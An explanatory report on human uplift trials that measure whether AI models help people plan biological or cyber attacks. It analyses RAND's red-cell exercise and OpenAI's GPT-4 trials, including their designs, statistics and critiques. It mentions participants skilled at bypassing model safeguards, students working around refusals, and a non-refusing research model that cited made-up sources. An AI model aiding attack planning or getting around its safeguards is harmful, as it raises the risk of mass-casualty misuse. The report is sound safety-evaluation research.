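# Who takes part in human uplift trials for AI misuse risk, and what the trials cost

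## What is a human uplift trial, and why does it matter who takes part?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have access to an AI system with people who do not, on tasks relevant to misuse, such as planning or carrying out steps of an attack. *Uplift* is how much better people perform with the AI than without it. Most of these trials concern biology, where the fear is that a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to hacking tasks on behalf of the British government.

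The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* defines human uplift trials as studies that assess how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. The comparison makes the trials useful because a model adds nothing if it only repeats what a search engine would have found in a minute.

The word "uplift" is used in different ways. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running human uplift studies. They include any study of AI's effect on human performance, whether in law, education or weapons research. They also call the term a misnomer, since a study may find no gain, or even a loss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that OpenAI has used "uplift" for differences between model versions,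 with no human involved. In this report, it means a gain for people on tasks relevant to misuse.

### The basic design

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called *arms*. The AI arm can use a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and the web. The other arm, the *internet-only control*, can use the web but no language model. Everyone attempts the same tasks. Graders score the work without knowing which arm it came from, and the researchers compare the two arms' scores.

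Participants must be assigned to the arms at random because people who choose to use AI probably differ from people who don't. They may be younger, keener or better at computing, and any gap in the scores might reflect those differences. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure, but two arms of ten people can still easily differ by luck.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a simple uplift trial. The company recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the web, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each person did five written tasks in random order, so that practice would not favour any one task.

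Blind scoring takes more effort when the product is a physical sample. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an independent statistician made the random draw. Two couriers with no role in the assessment then collected the samples, and staff shuffled the two arms' samples together before judging them.

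Participants can't be blinded, because anyone using a chatbot knows it. Their expectations of AI may therefore affect how they work, regardless of how good the model is. Paskov and colleagues let researchers decide whether to treat this effect as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. For misuse trials, treating it as part of real use seems reasonable, because a real attacker would have expectations too.

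It is hard to keep the control arm from using AI. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and a participant can open a chatbot at home in the evening. One of the practitioners in those interviews contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops, blocked language models on the devices and the network, and barred participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions. When control participants use AI anyway, the difference between the arms shrinks, and a helpful model will look less helpful than it is.

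Last, the researchers must choose the trial's *endpoint*, the result they will measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, notes that uplift studies can take place on paper or in a *wet lab*, where participants handle real biological materials. On paper, the endpoint is often a score out of ten for a written plan. In a wet lab, it can be whether each participant completed the set of tasks. Careful teams register the main endpoint publicly before they start, so that nobody can pick the most striking result afterwards.

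### Why a test of the model alone is not enough

Testing the model by itself is much cheaper. Evaluators can run a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers, on a new model within days, whereas a trial needs new participants every time. Models also score well on benchmarks. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial and wrote about it for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

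A beginner using o3 may still not perform like a virologist. As Hong and colleagues point out, experts write the benchmark questions and use the right technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Written questions also don't test the manual side of laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that even benchmarks aimed at practical laboratory skill miss many real-world complexities.

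Automated tests can also underestimate how much help people get from a model. OpenAI argued for human participants by saying that a person can get better information out of a model than an automated test does, by rewording requests, correcting mistakes and following up. So nobody can correct a benchmark score by subtracting a fixed amount for human error, because the size and even the direction of the correction depend on who is using the model.

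Benchmarks also lack a comparison with ordinary tools, as does *red-teaming*, in which specialists try to get dangerous material out of a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teamers stop once the harmful text appears. This leaves unknown whether a person could act on the text or could have found it with a search engine. They recommend testing people without AI, the AI alone, and people with AI. Researchers can use the AI-only condition to detect when participants are merely passing on the model's answer, in which case their own skill hardly matters.

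### How participants differ

A *novice* is a participant with little or no training in the field the trial tests. An *expert* has advanced training, usually a PhD and professional experience. These definitions are loose and vary between trials. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. OpenAI required its experts to have a PhD and professional laboratory experience, and its students to have taken at least one university course in biology. Aguirre and colleagues sorted participants into novices and "technical" participants. Somebody with a year of biology lectures and no laboratory experience could be a student in OpenAI's trial and a novice in Hong's.

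A single scale from beginner to expert is too crude to describe participants, because knowing a field is separate from being able to do its hands-on work. Half of the novices in the laboratory trial were studying biological sciences or related subjects but lacked practice.

Participants' skill with AI also matters, because getting the best help a system can give, which researchers call *elicitation*, depends partly on the user. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used such tools would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning them. People with subject knowledge don't necessarily have this skill. In OpenAI's sample, around half the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did.

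Training can narrow the gap, but if only the AI arm gets a lesson, that lesson may also teach participants about the subject. The measured benefit of the model will then include what they learned from the lesson. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, and recommend training both arms. The laboratory trial did this, giving everyone a four-hour course before randomly assigning them to arms.

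An attacker's motivation and time are harder to imitate. The attackers people worry about are determined and may have months, while trial participants work for a fee on a fixed schedule. Sessions lasted at most five hours at OpenAI, and the laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest adding bonuses for reaching milestones to fair hourly pay, but note that bonuses also give participants a reason to cheat. They add that what a novice can learn from an AI in days may differ greatly from what they can learn in months.

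The results may also depend on whether participants work alone or in teams. OpenAI tested people individually, and acknowledged that groups had carried out some past attacks. A team can combine a microbiologist's knowledge with someone else's skill at prompting. The AI may then help less because the team has fewer gaps to fill, or more because the team uses it better. A trial of individuals can't show which is true.

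### Standing in for an attacker

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so every participant is a substitute. They have to decide which features of the imagined attacker matter and find law-abiding people who share them. The people who are easiest to recruit may be a poor match. McCaslin and colleagues mention organisations that use their own employees, or only people with a security clearance. AI company staff are likely to be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and people with clearances may know far more about the subject.

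Trials with different participants therefore answer different questions. A trial with novices tests whether AI lets people do something they couldn't do before, while a trial with PhD biologists tests whether it helps already capable people overcome the obstacles that remain. Results from one group don't transfer to the other. Experts may gain a lot even if novices gain nothing, because experts can tell good advice from bad. If a trial finds no gain for experts, they may have already known the information the model provided. People disagree about which kind of trial to fund when the budget is limited.

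One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people don't distinguish between how well users do with AI today and how well they would do after a few years of practice with a released model. A trial with ordinary users measures current performance, but safety decisions often depend on performance after that practice. Participants who are already fluent with AI are a closer match for those future users.

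For these reasons, the statement "AI gives uplift" means little on its own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives researchers a template for stating the population, task, kind of AI access, comparison, period and estimated effect. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum likewise asks companies to state participants' expertise in biology and experience with the AI.

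### The gain and the level reached

Suppose a task scored out of 10, where 10 means a complete and correct plan. The figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 3 | 2 points | 3.0 |
| Expert | 6 | 7 | 1 point | 1.17 |

The novice gains twice as many points as the expert, and the difference is even larger as a ratio of final to starting score. But the novice's plan is still hopeless, while the expert's is much closer to success. The gain shows how much the AI helped, but judging who is now dangerous requires looking at the final score and how much of it the person had before using the AI.

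Vaccaro and colleagues make the ratio their main measure, partly because it allows comparison between tasks scored on different scales. When people without AI score zero, the ratio is infinite, and the researchers treat this as a sign that the AI has created a new capability. This is sensible for a yes-or-no endpoint, where it means that someone with AI did what nobody without it could do. It is less sensible on a ten-point scale, because a rise from 0 to 1 would also count as a new capability.

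The mean gain also doesn't show how many participants reached a worrying score. If ten experts each score 6 without AI and the AI lifts all of them to 7, the mean gain is one point. If it lifts five of them to 8 and doesn't help the rest, the mean gain is still one point, but five people have reached a level that might worry a biosecurity specialist. OpenAI therefore reported both the mean gain and the number of participants who scored 8 or more, though it acknowledged that nobody knows exactly which score would be dangerous. AI companies face the same difficulty when they write risk thresholds into their safety policies.

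### Reading the numbers

Another invented example introduces a few statistical terms that recur in every trial. Suppose 100 people take part, 50 in each arm, and the endpoint is completing a task. Five succeed in the control arm and ten in the AI arm.

The *base rate* is the share of the control group that succeeds, here 10 percent. The *risk ratio* is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm: 20 percent over 10 percent, or 2. (The name comes from medicine, where the thing counted is usually an illness. A ratio of 1 means no difference.)

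The AI seems to have doubled success, but the difference is only five people. The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference. Here it is about 0.13, counting only gaps in the AI's favour. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one would not qualify. This does not show that the AI is useless. Nor does a p-value of 0.13 mean there is a 13 percent chance that the AI has no effect, though people often read it that way.

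A *confidence interval* is more informative. It gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95 percent interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repeated trials. In the example, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.4. The AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by five, and a policymaker would want to know that the results are consistent with both.

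*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, a trial with 50 people in each arm would find a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical standards should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so they keep the threshold at 0.05 and ask for at least 95 percent power. They also want a claim of safety to rest on evidence that the effect lies within limits set in advance, since failing to find a significant difference proves very little. Their position looks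 stronger for misuse trials, because with a fixed number of participants, a stricter threshold lowers power and makes a small trial even more likely to find no significant effect.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies, favouring detailed description of how AI changes what people do. Description can explain why a participant failed, but it is less useful for judging whether the AI arm did better than chance would explain. People deciding whether to release a model often need some answer to that question.

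The choice of participants also affects whether a trial can detect a benefit from AI. If 1 percent of novices succeed unaided and AI triples that rate, a trial with 100 people in each arm should expect one success without AI and three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the participants are experts who nearly all succeed unaided, AI can't raise their success rate much. A trial is most informative when the task is hard but achievable for its participants, and researchers have to guess how hard it will be before anyone has tried it.

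## How much did team makeup matter in RAND's attack-planning exercise?

In the summer of 2023 RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, ran an early uplift trial with a control group that had only the internet. Students in an earlier classroom exercise had used chatbots to plan a biological attack, but nobody attempted the task without one, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. In RAND's trial, teams of researchers wrote attack plans and specialists scored them. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), reported no significant difference between teams with AI and teams without it. They also concluded, on much thinner evidence, that a team's members seemed to matter more than its access to AI.

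### The teams and their task

The main experiment had 12 three-person teams, which RAND called red cells. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with experience of language models. Some members knew little about past biological attacks, which RAND accepted because it wanted to learn whether a model could supply knowledge that the attackers lacked.

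Each cell worked on one of four scenarios, playing a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company helping a hostile state prepare for war. Every scenario had three red cells. One could use only the web, one also had a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had LLM B. RAND randomly assigned the cells to scenarios and kinds of access. Each cell had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per member, to write a detailed plan.

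RAND withheld the two models' names to keep readers from drawing conclusions about any one product. Both models dated from summer 2023 and had their safeguards in place.

### How the specialists scored the plans

Four biologists scored whether each plan's biology would work, and four security specialists scored the rest of the operation, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the two average scores and took the square root to get the plan's *viability*. An attack needs both parts, so a plan with unworkable biology should score low even if the rest is excellent. Under this formula, a plan with 3 for both parts gets 3, while a plan with 5 for one and 1 for the other gets 2.2.

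The specialists first scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the person who had given the lowest score explained their reasoning, the person who had given the highest score replied, and the others added anything the first two had missed. Everyone then submitted a final score. Final scores were, on average, more than half a point lower than initial scores.

Four of the eight specialist judges worked for RAND or for Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that helped to design the study, as did all the participants. There is no sign that this favoured either arm, but the judges and participants came from a small professional circle. Peppin and colleagues found that Gryphon was behind three of the four early studies they reviewed, and noted that the participants' expertise varied little.

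### What the red cells scored

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight red cells with AI scored an average of 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the 3.52 average of the four cells without it (p = 0.64). Cells with LLM A did slightly better than the control cells (0.12 points, p = 0.87), and cells with LLM B did worse (0.56 points, p = 0.25). No plan came near 7, the lowest score that counts as satisfactory on RAND's scale.

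The chat logs and interviews contain possible reasons why the models helped so little. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The cell with LLM B in scenario 1 was pleased with the model and felt it had got the information it needed, but received the lowest score of the 12 cells.

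With so few cells, one unusual team can change the result. The internet-only cell in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and scored lower than any other control cell. Leaving out scenario 4 increases the AI arm's deficit from 0.22 points to nearly 0.6. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their sample could only have detected a change of about one point or more.

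### The crimson and black cells

RAND also ran three cells with a different makeup, all on scenario 3. Two *crimson* cells were made up of people with relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One *black* cell was made up of people who were highly experienced with language models, including bypassing their safeguards, but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added the black cell partway through, after noticing that the red cells were struggling to get useful help from the models.

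The three added cells were as small as the others. Mouton and colleagues thank 45 red teamers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, which makes three people for each of the 15 cells. RAND's findings about unusual teams therefore come from six people in the crimson cells and three in the black one.

| Cell in scenario 3 | Model | Biology | Operations | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | None | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.57 |
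| Red | LLM A | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.37 |
| Red | LLM B | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Crimson | LLM A | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| Crimson | LLM B | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Black | LLM B | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.24 |

The viability score of 1.25 for the second crimson cell looks like an error. RAND's formula should give 1.94 for scores of 3.00 in biology and 1.25 in operations. The correction doesn't change the ranking, and the crimson cells still come last and third from last among the 15 cells.

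The black cell scored highest. Three teams worked on the same scenario with the same model, and their scores ranged from 1.25 (or 1.94) to 5.24, whereas access to AI changed the average by only 0.22. Mouton and colleagues inferred from the crimson cells' poor results and the black cell's good one that team composition was the greater source of variability.

### Does the evidence support RAND's reading?

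The 0.22 isn't really comparable to the gap between the black and crimson cells. It is a difference between averages, so the luck of individual teams partly cancels out. Luck affects the gap more because it compares single teams. Single red cells with AI also differed a lot from the control cell in their scenario, from 1.23 points below it to 1.23 above.

A fairer comparison divides the variation among the 12 red-cell scores by source. The scenario accounts for about half, which fits the specialists' view that some scenarios were much harder than others. The kind of access accounts for about 13 percent, no more than we would expect from chance. The remaining 38 percent is everything else, including differences between teams and noise in the scoring. So RAND was right that AI access explained little. But the red cells were all supposed to have the same mix of skills, so we can't tell from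 the differences between them what a different mix would do.

The only evidence on whether team makeup changes uplift comes from the three added cells, all of which had AI. Mouton and colleagues write that they randomly assigned all 15 cells to their kinds of access, yet no crimson or black cell was in the internet-only arm. They concede that they can't tell how the crimson cells would have done without AI. Those cells might have scored even lower, which would mean AI helped the least knowledgeable participants, or they might have done better with a search engine alone. Lizka (2024), in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how much to read into three teams that all used AI. To find out whether makeup changes uplift, RAND would have needed several cells of each kind, some with AI and some without.

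The black cell's first place is also doubtful. It started and finished later than the others, so only four specialists scored its plan, two in biology and two in operations, and they did not hold the group discussion. That discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off the black cell's 5.24 leaves 4.74, which is below the best red cell's 5.11 but still more than a point above every red cell in scenario 3. The missing discussion therefore probably explains the black cell's first place, but not all of its lead over the red cells in scenario 3.

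RAND chose the black cell's members for their skill with language models. After reviewing the chat logs and talking to the members, RAND concluded that their skill at getting past safeguards had not affected their performance. They had done well in biology because they read published research diligently and interpreted it well, and they had not relied on the model for the central tactics of their operation. If that account is right, the black cell succeeded because its members were good at working with published research, which RAND had neither selected for nor measured.

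The operations scores also don't match what the cells' labels would suggest. The two crimson cells had operational experience and scored 3.00 and 1.25, while the internet-only red cell scored 3.00. The black cell had no such experience but scored 5.00, the highest operations score in the study. If relevant experience were what mattered, the crimson cells should have outscored the black cell. In the comments under Lizka's post, Jeff Kaufman suggested that people who are good at getting past safeguards may also be good at thinking creatively about causing harm. He also suggested that the result might just reflect chance in who was in which cell. With only one black cell, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

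The exercise supports a weaker version of RAND's claim. Teams differed enough to hide any modest effect of AI in a trial of this size, and a few able or careless people could have changed the result. That is a good reason to distrust a comparison between eight cells and four, but it isn't evidence that a particular background makes someone more dangerous, or that AI would help one background more than another.

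### Walsh's criticism

Walsh (2024) was more willing to accept RAND's reading of the black cell in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. He thought a team's membership probably mattered more than whether it had a language model. He also described the cell's members as adept at interpreting the academic literature about chatbots, but Mouton and colleagues meant the biology literature. Walsh's version makes the result look as if it came from expertise in AI.

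Walsh's criticisms of the main result are stronger. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although it had only tested planning. Turning a good plan into a working weapon takes much more work, and a model might help more or less with the laboratory work than with the writing. He also objected that RAND had not named the models, so no one can relate the results to a particular model's capabilities.

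He also pointed out that the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants. This is true, but in RAND's trial the cells with AI scored lower, so a larger trial with the same averages would have shown that the models made planning worse. The small sample is still a problem because the true effect might have been positive, and a trial with 12 cells could easily have missed it.

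Walsh's criticism of the scoring may be the most useful for studying team makeup. A single viability score hides the fact that two plans can score equally low for different reasons. The red cell with LLM A in scenario 3 had a decent operational plan but hopeless biology, while the second crimson cell had the opposite problem. Walsh wanted a systematic comparison of why the plans failed, and Mouton and colleagues had themselves proposed splitting the two scores into finer ones. With a record of why each plan failed, RAND could have checked whether teams without a biologist failed at the biology and whether AI filled that gap.

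He did credit RAND for its four open-ended scenarios, which he thought made its results easier to generalise than those of OpenAI's single-scenario trial.

### What later researchers changed

The result applies to the models of summer 2023. Mouton and colleagues said they could not tell how far attack planning was beyond those models' abilities, and that later models might be capable of it. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, concluded from conversations with three 2024 models that such models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. It included no comparison with people using only the web, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it makes the 2023 result a poor guide to current systems.

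Mouton and colleagues wanted future exercises to have more teams, with more uniform skills, and to give every team the same background information at the start. In the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, including Guest, practitioners were especially concerned that skill with AI might differ between the arms. They suggested measuring this skill during recruitment and randomising within each skill level, so that every arm gets a similar share of experienced users.

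Amazon's researchers did something close to this on a much larger scale. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans individually. Biology participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The researchers also tried to spread experience with language models evenly across the groups. The biology part alone had 139 participants, so one unusually diligent reader could not shift an average as much as a single cell could in RAND's exercise.

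## Did biology PhDs gain more than students in OpenAI's trial?

In January 2024, the same month that RAND reported on its trial with a dozen teams, OpenAI published a trial with 100 people working alone. Biologists with PhDs gained 0.88 points from GPT-4 on a ten-point accuracy scale, while students gained 0.25. But the two groups used different versions of the model, and the difference was probably too small to distinguish from chance.

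### The tasks and the scoring

Each group of 50 had 25 people in the AI arm and 25 in the internet-only control. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had helped RAND, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes. Only two of the 100 participants failed to finish within the five-hour limit.

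OpenAI told control participants that any use of generative AI, including AI answers built into search engines, would disqualify them. People in the AI arms didn't have to use the model, and some never did, while others used nothing else. The trial therefore measured the benefit of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the benefit of using it. OpenAI defended this design by arguing that real attackers may also overlook a useful tool.

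A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology scored the answers without knowing which arm they came from. A second specialist confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them with an automated grader. *Accuracy* measured whether an answer had all the key steps, and *completeness* measured whether it had the practical details needed to carry them out. The graders also scored innovation, and OpenAI recorded the time taken and asked participants to rate each task's difficulty.

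The accuracy score punished early mistakes heavily. Anyone who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer, because in practice the work would already have failed. Walsh objected that a person who made one early error could score about the same as a person who knew nothing. It also makes the average gain hard to interpret, since 0.88 points could come from a few people avoiding one early mistake or from everyone improving slightly. (Walsh also described the trial as using a single scenario, but each task concerned a different process and biological agent.)

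### What the participants scored

GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score on almost every task in both groups. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The completeness gains may be partly due to longer answers. Language models produce long answers full of relevant detail, whereas people searching the web don't always write down everything they find. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not tell whether participants understood more or just wrote more. The graders weren't told who had used the model, but long answers might have helped them guess.

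Innovation scores were low in every arm, perhaps because participants had no reason to invent a new method when a known one would work. GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material participants could find with an ordinary search, which would have left less for the model to add.

More experts scored 8 or above with GPT-4 than without it, but this difference wasn't significant either. Hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 except on the ideation task, so the trial provides little evidence on whether GPT-4 helps people reach a fully correct answer.

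### Why the two groups are hard to compare

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version, trained not to refuse | Standard version |
| Conversations with a refusal | 3 (about 1%) | 30 (about 10%) |
| Daily use of language models | Very few | About half |
| Supervision | In person at a secure site, phones confiscated | Live supervised sessions |
| Median time for all tasks | 3.03 hours | 3.16 hours |
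| Accuracy gain | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness gain | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The most serious problem with comparing the two groups is that OpenAI, for security reasons, gave the research version of the model only to the experts. Students with the standard version spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get past its refusals. The trial can't show whether they would have gained as much as the experts with the research version, or would still have gained little because they did not know what to ask.

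It isn't clear how much the refusals hindered the students. The counts in the table come from a search for typical refusal wording. When OpenAI had GPT-4 look for refusals and technical errors instead, it found 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts, a much smaller difference than in the table. Both counts include some connection failures.

The research version also differed in ways unrelated to safety. In a sample of conversations, it wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more figures and was more likely to cite sources, some of which it made up. Longer lists could have raised the experts' completeness scores even if their expertise made no difference.

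Paskov and colleagues consider it a threat to a trial's validity when participants use different model versions at the same time. In OpenAI's trial, this threat applies only to comparisons between experts and students. Within each group, everyone in the AI arm had the same version, so comparing that arm with the group's control arm is still fair.

OpenAI had wanted the students to be beginners, but their median age was 25 and they were more educated and experienced than it had expected. On the magnification and formulation tasks, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it. Since the students' average gain was only a quarter of a point, they may not have been far behind the experts even without GPT-4. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or about how they compared with experts.

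The students had more experience with AI, which should have favoured them. OpenAI found no link between this experience and accuracy, though with so few participants it could easily have missed one. It trained everyone to use language models, and the experts needed less prompting skill because their version of GPT-4 did not refuse requests. The experts also asked more detailed questions, which is some evidence that expertise helped them to use the model, but this comes from a small sample of conversations.

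A supervisor watched the experts' screens, but OpenAI describes no equivalent check on the students. If students in the control arm secretly used a chatbot, the trial could have understated the students' gain, though there is no evidence that any did.

### Vetting and the size of the sample

Every participant was a US citizen or permanent resident and had passed a criminal background check. They signed non-disclosure agreements and gave informed consent under the supervision of Gryphon's ethics board. Their training covered how to handle sensitive information and the risks of research that can be used for good or harm. OpenAI ran the models on isolated servers, which participants could access only during the experiment.

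Background checks can't remove the risk that a participant will later misuse or leak what they learned. Each repetition of the trial exposes new people to information about biological threats, as do similar trials at other AI companies. OpenAI therefore wanted to keep the total number of people exposed as low as it could without ruining the study. It also based each task on a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the five answers into a plan for one weapon.

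This creates a conflict that most experiments don't have, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but exposes more people to the material. Doubling a sample reduces the *standard error*, the typical amount by which chance moves an estimate, by only about 29 percent. A trial with 200 people would therefore have exposed twice as many for a modest gain in precision. Time and cost, including the cost of security, also limited the sample. OpenAI acknowledged that with 25 people in each arm it could detect only very large effects.

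Participants mostly saw what any determined searcher could find online, which somewhat weakens the case for such a small sample. But a trial also gives participants a reason to look for dangerous material, and they learn which questions matter.

### The dispute over statistical significance

OpenAI compared the AI and control arms with one-sided *t*-tests, a standard way to compare two averages. They counted only differences in the AI's favour. OpenAI ran one test for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, making 50 in total. If GPT-4 made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be a 92 percent chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

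The *Bonferroni correction* reduces the risk of such false alarms by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a result would need a p-value below 0.001. *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the correction, notes the usual criticism that it is too conservative, making researchers more likely to miss real effects.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested nothing else, because it would not have needed to correct for multiple comparisons. It did not specify which group it meant, but it was probably the experts, whose gain was larger.

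Most of the public heard only the reassuring version, such as *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), which reported "at most" a slight risk the day after the study was published. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, replied that February with *When looked at carefully, OpenAI's new study on GPT-4 and bioweapons is deeply worrisome* (2024). He argued that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever one works. In his view, OpenAI didn't need it because they had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate.

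Marcus is right that correcting for 50 comparisons is a poor way to answer that question. It gives the experts' overall accuracy no more weight than how difficult students found the release task. But OpenAI had listed five measures without naming a main endpoint, so if completeness had shown the only clear gain, someone could have called that the obvious question instead. A milder correction would have been reasonable. For example, testing total accuracy once in each group would put the threshold at 0.025. Marcus's proposal for a follow-up with more experts and a single test registered in advance was better still.

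Marcus's other statistical arguments are weaker. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few more of the capable experts, it would probably have done better on every task, so the 1-in-32 figure exaggerates the evidence.

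He also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it, and he read this as a fourfold increase in success. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17 even without any correction. Picking out one striking task after seeing the results is also what the correction is meant to guard against.

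Marcus had a stronger case when he objected to people taking reassurance from the trial. A non-significant result from 25 people per arm can't show that GPT-4 is harmless, and a single malicious expert could do enormous damage. OpenAI largely agreed. It noted that researchers designed many modern statistical methods to avoid false positives, but in a test meant to warn of danger, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. So it is odd that OpenAI used such a conservative correction for its headline result.

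*The STROBE guidelines and the Αristotelian mesotes curve* describes a similar difficulty in medicine. Results that survive the correction are very unlikely to be flukes, but clinicians who rely only on corrected results may never hear about the borderline ones. OpenAI published its borderline result, but in a footnote that many readers would have missed.

Later accounts of the trial left out details or got them wrong. Peppin and colleagues list it in their table of early studies as finding no statistically significant uplift. Walsh overstated the results, writing that they would have been significant without the correction, when OpenAI had conceded this only for total accuracy. Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal evaluations had no control groups or randomisation, which is wrong for this trial.

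OpenAI's tests do not settle whether experts gained more than students, because they compared people with and without GPT-4 within each group. The experts' accuracy gain was 0.63 points larger than the students'. If both gains had the same standard error, the standard error of this difference would be about 1.4 times as large, because it combines the uncertainty in both. For the difference to be significant at the usual two-sided 5 percent level, each gain would need a standard error below about 0.23. The experts' gain of 0.88 would then be almost four standard errors above zero, enough to pass even a correction for 50 comparisons. It did not pass, so the difference between the groups was probably not significant either.

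The trial is therefore modest evidence that a version of GPT-4 without refusals helped biologists find information, but very weak evidence that their expertise made them benefit more than students.

### A later trial with the same models for both groups

OpenAI fixed the main flaw within months. In the trial reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), it randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Gryphon again helped design the questions, which covered the same five stages. OpenAI published the share of passing answers as a plot.

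Luca Righetti, writing for Planned Obsolescence in late 2024, read the plot as showing that novices passed 20 to 30 percent of the time with the internet alone and 50 to 70 percent with GPT-4o. Experts with only the internet passed 30 to 50 percent of the time. If he read it correctly, novices with GPT-4o did better than experts without it. He gives no figures for experts with GPT-4o, so we can't tell which group gained more, but the novices' gain looks far larger than the students' gain of a quarter of a point in January. That comparison is rough because both the model and the way OpenAI reported scores had changed.

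OpenAI still rated GPT-4o as low risk for biological threats. In September 2024, it rated its next major model, o1-preview, as medium risk after finding that the model was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack.

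## Whom do AI companies recruit for their own trials?

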